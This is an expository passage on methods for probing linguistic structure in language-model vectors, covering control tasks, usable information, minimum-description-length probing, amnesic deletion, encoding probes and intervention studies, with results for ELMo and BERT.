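Tree edges need a different control. In the real task, the probe picks each word's head from the words in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang couldn't assign each word a fixed random position, because sentences differ in length, so they randomly assigned each word a rule to attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. Suppose "the" and "cat" get the rule "first", "dog" gets "itself" and "chased" gets "last". In "the dog chased the cat", both "the"s and "cat" then attach to the first "the", "dog" attaches to itself, and "chased" attaches to "cat". These attachments don't form a tree, but the probe still has to pick a word in the sentence for each word to attach to, as in the real task.

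The table shows accuracy in percent for the first layer of ELMo. The simplest probe is linear for tags and bilinear for heads. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a matrix and then by the other word's vector.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real heads | Random heads | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
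| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

A hidden layer of 1,000 units added 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so the probe used the extra capacity almost entirely for memorising. Cutting the layer to ten units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't make the hidden-layer probes for tags more selective.

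For heads the choice is harder, because the larger probes really are better at the real task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function can't reach some of ELMo's information about trees. But the probe with one hidden layer learned random heads slightly better than real ones, so its 92.3 percent alone says little about ELMo. (The selectivities for heads and tags aren't comparable. Memorising one of three rules takes 1.6 bits per word, while one of 45 tags can take up to 5.5.)

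These controls work because words recur. Whole sentences and formulas rarely do, so the control labels for their vectors have to depend on something else that repeats. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed, which happens more often for early states. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which leaves only the effect of position. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the real probes beat this second control by an average of about 0.28 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 0.26 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A similar control for a top-symbol decoder could shuffle the labels among formulas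 of the same length.

### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the preference for simple probes. A network computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and by the data-processing inequality no computation can add information about the tree:

I(tree; vector) ≤ I(tree; sentence).

The two sides are equal if the network gives every sentence its own vector. A perfect probe would then give the same result for every such network, so we would learn something about the language from it but nothing about the network.

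Real probes aren't perfect, and give only a lower bound. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about the label before one sees the vector, and let H_q be the probe's average surprise at the right answer, both in bits. Then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q.

A better probe lowers H_q and brings the bound closer to the true value, so limiting the probe in any way makes the estimate worse. On this view, finding the structure and learning the task are the same thing, so it makes no sense to ask which one a probe did.

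Pimentel and colleagues also thought that selectivity rewards the wrong quality. The ideal probe for random tags is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data, so a selective probe is one that memorises badly. But people have to memorise words to learn a language, and it isn't obvious why a probe should be bad at memorising.

Their own experiments showed a problem with this position. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and trained 50 probes for each estimate to find the best. For English dependency labels, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits. It fell to 1.00 with fastText and to 0.45 with BERT. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12 percent of the initial uncertainty and was the largest gain in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did no better than fastText in six of the eleven. In theory it can't do worse, because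 a BERT vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector, but the probes had failed to extract the information. So even the best probe's score depended on how easy the information was to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues ended by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

The gains are also small because the tasks are easy. *Pareto Probing*, which evaluates probes by the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, reports that vectors without context do almost as well as contextual ones on tags and dependency labels, but far worse on full dependency parsing.

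### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one such definition shortly before. One first fixes a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average surprise that any probe in V achieves when it receives the vector, and H_V(T) is the lowest when it receives nothing. The usable information is

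I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If the family V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message creates usable information for a reader who lacks the key.

The scrambled code for the formulas p ∧ r, q ∧ r, p ∨ r and q ∨ r is a small example of this. Both the original and the scrambled vectors carry 1 bit of mutual information about the top symbol. For linear probes, the original vectors have 1 bit of usable information and the scrambled ones have none. A linear probe can get three of the four scrambled vectors right, but the more confident it is about those three, the greater its loss on the fourth, so its average log loss never falls below the 1 bit it would get by guessing at random.

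*Conditional probing* uses this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Replacing each sentence with an arbitrary serial number preserves all the mutual information, but the serial numbers are not a good representation of syntax. The paper concludes that probing shouldn't aim to estimate mutual information.

It also corrects a common way of using baselines. Researchers often subtract the score for plain word vectors from the score for contextual ones. Suppose a contextual vector contains only the part-of-speech information that the word itself leaves open. It would lose to the plain word vector, since most words aren't ambiguous, and the subtraction would come out negative. *Conditional probing* instead trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the contextual vector together:

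gain = score(baseline + vector) − score(baseline).

The new method helped with a puzzle that Hewitt and Liang had left open. Linear probes for tags were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Perhaps the first layer only made it easier to recognise the word. By plain subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits about the tag to what the word vector gave, and the second added 0.16. With the new method, they added 0.22 and 0.20. For dependency labels, the figures rose from 0.99 and 0.81 to 1.00 and 0.87. The first layer stayed ahead, but half of its lead on tags had come from word identity.

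### Counting the effort in bits

Usable information assumes that the probe has found the best function in its family, and ignores how many examples that took. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, made the number of examples part of the score. Imagine a sender who has both the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far, and its predictions shorten the code for the next block. The total length is

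L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples soon predicts well, and the rest of the labels cost little.

Suppose a shuffled list contains 64 formulas, half with ∧ at the top and half with ∨, and each occurs 16 times. Encoder A turns a formula into 0 for ∧ and 1 for ∨. Encoder B gives each formula an arbitrary serial number from 1 to 64. The probe is a lookup table that repeats the label it has seen with a value and guesses evenly on a new value, and the sender transmits one label at a time. By the end of the list, the probe is right on all 64 formulas with either encoder. With A, it has to guess only on the first 0 and the first 1, so the labels take 2 bits to send. With B, it has to guess the first time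 each formula appears, so they take 64 bits. Once the probe has seen 16 different formulas, including both connectives, it is right on all 64 with A. With B, it has stored labels for only those 16 and guesses half of the other 48 correctly on average, for an expected accuracy of 62.5 percent. Final accuracy is the same for both encoders, and so is usable information if V is the family of lookup tables.

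Voita and Titov applied the measure to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using the probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

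At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Of ten versions of the probe, eight were more accurate on the random tags at this layer, but the random tags had the longer code in all ten.

The random tags also became harder to learn in higher layers, although the probe stayed the same. Control accuracy therefore depends both on the probe's capacity and on how easily the probe can identify the word from the vector. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. Its probe scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective probe in the comparison. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that random labels can be unrelated to the vector, which is false because each label depends on a word that the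 vector identifies.

Voita and Titov also used a second code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights along with the labels. Training then removes units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels, so there is no need to search for a suitable probe size by hand, as Hewitt and Liang had done. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On the network's layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

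Finally, they compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. For dependency labels, accuracy was similar, at 94.0 percent for ELMo and 90.3 percent for the random version. The first code took 175 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 106 with the random network and 74 with the trained one, so the random network achieved about two thirds of the trained network's saving over word vectors alone. For phrase labels, it achieved only 12 percent of the saving by the first code but 53 percent by the second. Voita and Titov say that their two codes agree, which is true of how the codes rank the networks, but the size of a difference can vary widely from one code to the other.

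### Properties that the task never needed

A network might not use the information a probe finds in it, however the probe is scored. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on the same inference task as InferSent, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some encoders were trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others were trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. The researchers then tested whether a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences.

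With an LSTM encoder that averages its states, the probe identified tense correctly 82.8 percent of the time when training had made tense useless, and 82.9 percent when it hadn't. Guessing would give 50 percent. For the number of the subject, the figures were 78.8 and 79.5 percent. The probe's training and test sentences had different target words, so the probe couldn't have memorised which verbs were past.

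Much of this information came from the GloVe word vectors that Ravichander and colleagues used. When they started from random word vectors instead, the tense score of an encoder trained on the full inference data fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Training on past-tense sentences gives an encoder no reason to record or erase tense. The experiment shows that a probe can succeed on a property that played no part in the task. It doesn't show that an encoder ignores tense when tense would help, and it concerns properties of single words more than trees.

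### Removing a property and watching the predictions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from BERT's vectors and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They first trained a linear classifier for the property and deleted the directions it relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

If h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along w. A new classifier may find the property in other directions, so they repeated the process until a classifier could do almost no better than always naming the most common label. They deleted these components just before BERT turns its vectors into words.

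Any deletion can do damage, so they also deleted equally many random directions. BERT's accuracy was 94 percent with its vectors intact.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word accuracy after (%) | Word accuracy, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
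| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result for coarse parts of speech is convincing, because random deletion did little harm and targeted deletion did a lot. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also needs dependency labels, but the evidence for this is thin. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Random deletion alone accounts for 82 of the 87 points BERT lost.

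To check whether the deletion had also removed other information, they gave the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the output step. This fully restored the accuracy for most properties. For dependency labels, accuracy reached only 73.8 percent, so the deletion had removed other information too. The general objection to removal experiments is that they can delete more than the intended property. A word's dependency label is correlated with the word itself, its position and its part of speech, and a linear classifier for the label will use directions that carry all of these.

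BERT could see the words it had to predict in this test, so the task was mostly copying. Elazar and colleagues repeated it with the target words hidden, as in most of BERT's training. Accuracy was 57.0 percent with intact vectors and 4.67 percent after removing either dependency labels or random directions. By their count, the procedure had deleted 820 directions, more than the vector has, so in both cases BERT had to predict words from an empty vector. The test therefore cannot show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

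Phrase boundaries, in contrast, were easy for a probe to find, but deleting them slightly improved BERT's copying of visible words. When the words were hidden, deleting phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions, so BERT may use phrase ends a little. It may also use them in earlier layers but no longer in the last one, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. Their method also deletes only what a linear classifier can find.

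Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing each property. Six is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a probe can easily decode a property at a point in the network where that property does not matter.

### Predicting the vector from the syntax

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, dealt with correlated properties by turning the probe around. Their encoding probe receives linguistic features and predicts the vector by linear regression. The score is the share of the vector's variance that the features leave unexplained,

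U = 1 − R².

They then leave out one group of features, fit the regression again and see how much U rises. Suppose U is 0.50 with all features, 0.53 without syntax and 0.65 without word meanings. Among the listed features, only syntax explains 3 percent of the variance, and only word meanings explain another 15 percent. Ordinary probes don't allow this comparison, because their accuracies on different properties, such as 90 percent and 70 percent, aren't shares of the same total.

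The researchers applied the method to BERT and to wav2vec2, a speech model, using audiobook recordings and transcripts. The lexical features were fastText vectors. The syntactic features were each word's part of speech, dependency label, depth in the tree and position in the sentence, along with the depth of the whole tree and the length of the sentence. In both models, leaving out the lexical features worsened the results more than leaving out the syntactic ones. Leaving out the syntactic features always worsened the results somewhat, so correlation with individual words can't account for all the syntax that probes find.

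That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because two of the syntactic features, position and length, can be read from a plain list of words without the tree. The fastText vectors contain neither, so some of what the researchers credit to syntax may be word order. Testing position and length as a separate group would show how much.

The method can also show that a readable property is a minor part of the vector. After Shen and colleagues trained wav2vec2 to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from its top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance. A property that explains little variance could still be important, because a network might depend heavily on one direction out of 768. Shen and colleagues stress that their probe only observes the vectors, so it can't show whether the network uses a property.

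### Editing a vector towards another tree

Editing vectors can change them less than deleting information from them, and it allows a more specific prediction. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) starts from sentences with two possible trees and a missing word. To illustrate, the blank in "the girl saw the boy and the dog [blank] running" could be "were" if the girl saw that both were running, or "was" if the sentence joins two clauses and only the dog was running. The method takes a trained syntactic probe, changes the model's vectors until the probe outputs one of the two trees, and lets the remaining layers fill the blank.

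If the model uses the directions that the probe reads, an edit towards the first tree should make plural words more likely. It did with a three-layer distance probe that extends Hewitt and Manning's. The increase was statistically significant for edits in any of layers 6 to 14, and from layer 4 to layer 21 it was larger than the change from editing towards the other tree. Results were similar for a second set of sentences, in which a noun could be the object of one verb or the subject of the next.

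Edits with a depth probe had no consistent effect on the same sentences. The probe may score well without finding directions that the model uses for this choice, or the edits may have been too crude to change it. The successful edits could have added information about number as well as changing the tree, and that information alone would favour "were". The edits to GPT-OSS that moved an adjective between nouns were better controlled, because the researchers also tried each edit on a sentence where it fitted the word order but not the grammar.

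Behavioural tests examine a model's output instead of its vectors. Kulmizev and Nivre describe the standard example, in which a model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". A model that agreed with the nearest noun would choose "is". Success shows that the model's output follows the subject, but not which vectors carry the information. A probe can find the information in particular vectors, but can't show that the model uses it. Results from the two kinds of test don't match well. Graichen and colleagues found clear differences in how well models handle different grammatical phenomena, yet probing studies reported success about equally often for all of them.

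Interventions can test whether the network uses what a decoder finds. Graichen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà located a mechanism for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. When they shifted the relevant activations for Spanish sentences toward those for English ones, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural. This is direct evidence that the model uses the information, and that the two languages share part of the mechanism. But it concerns only the subject's number, which a model could carry forward without representing the rest of the tree. Only 19 percent of the work Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions.
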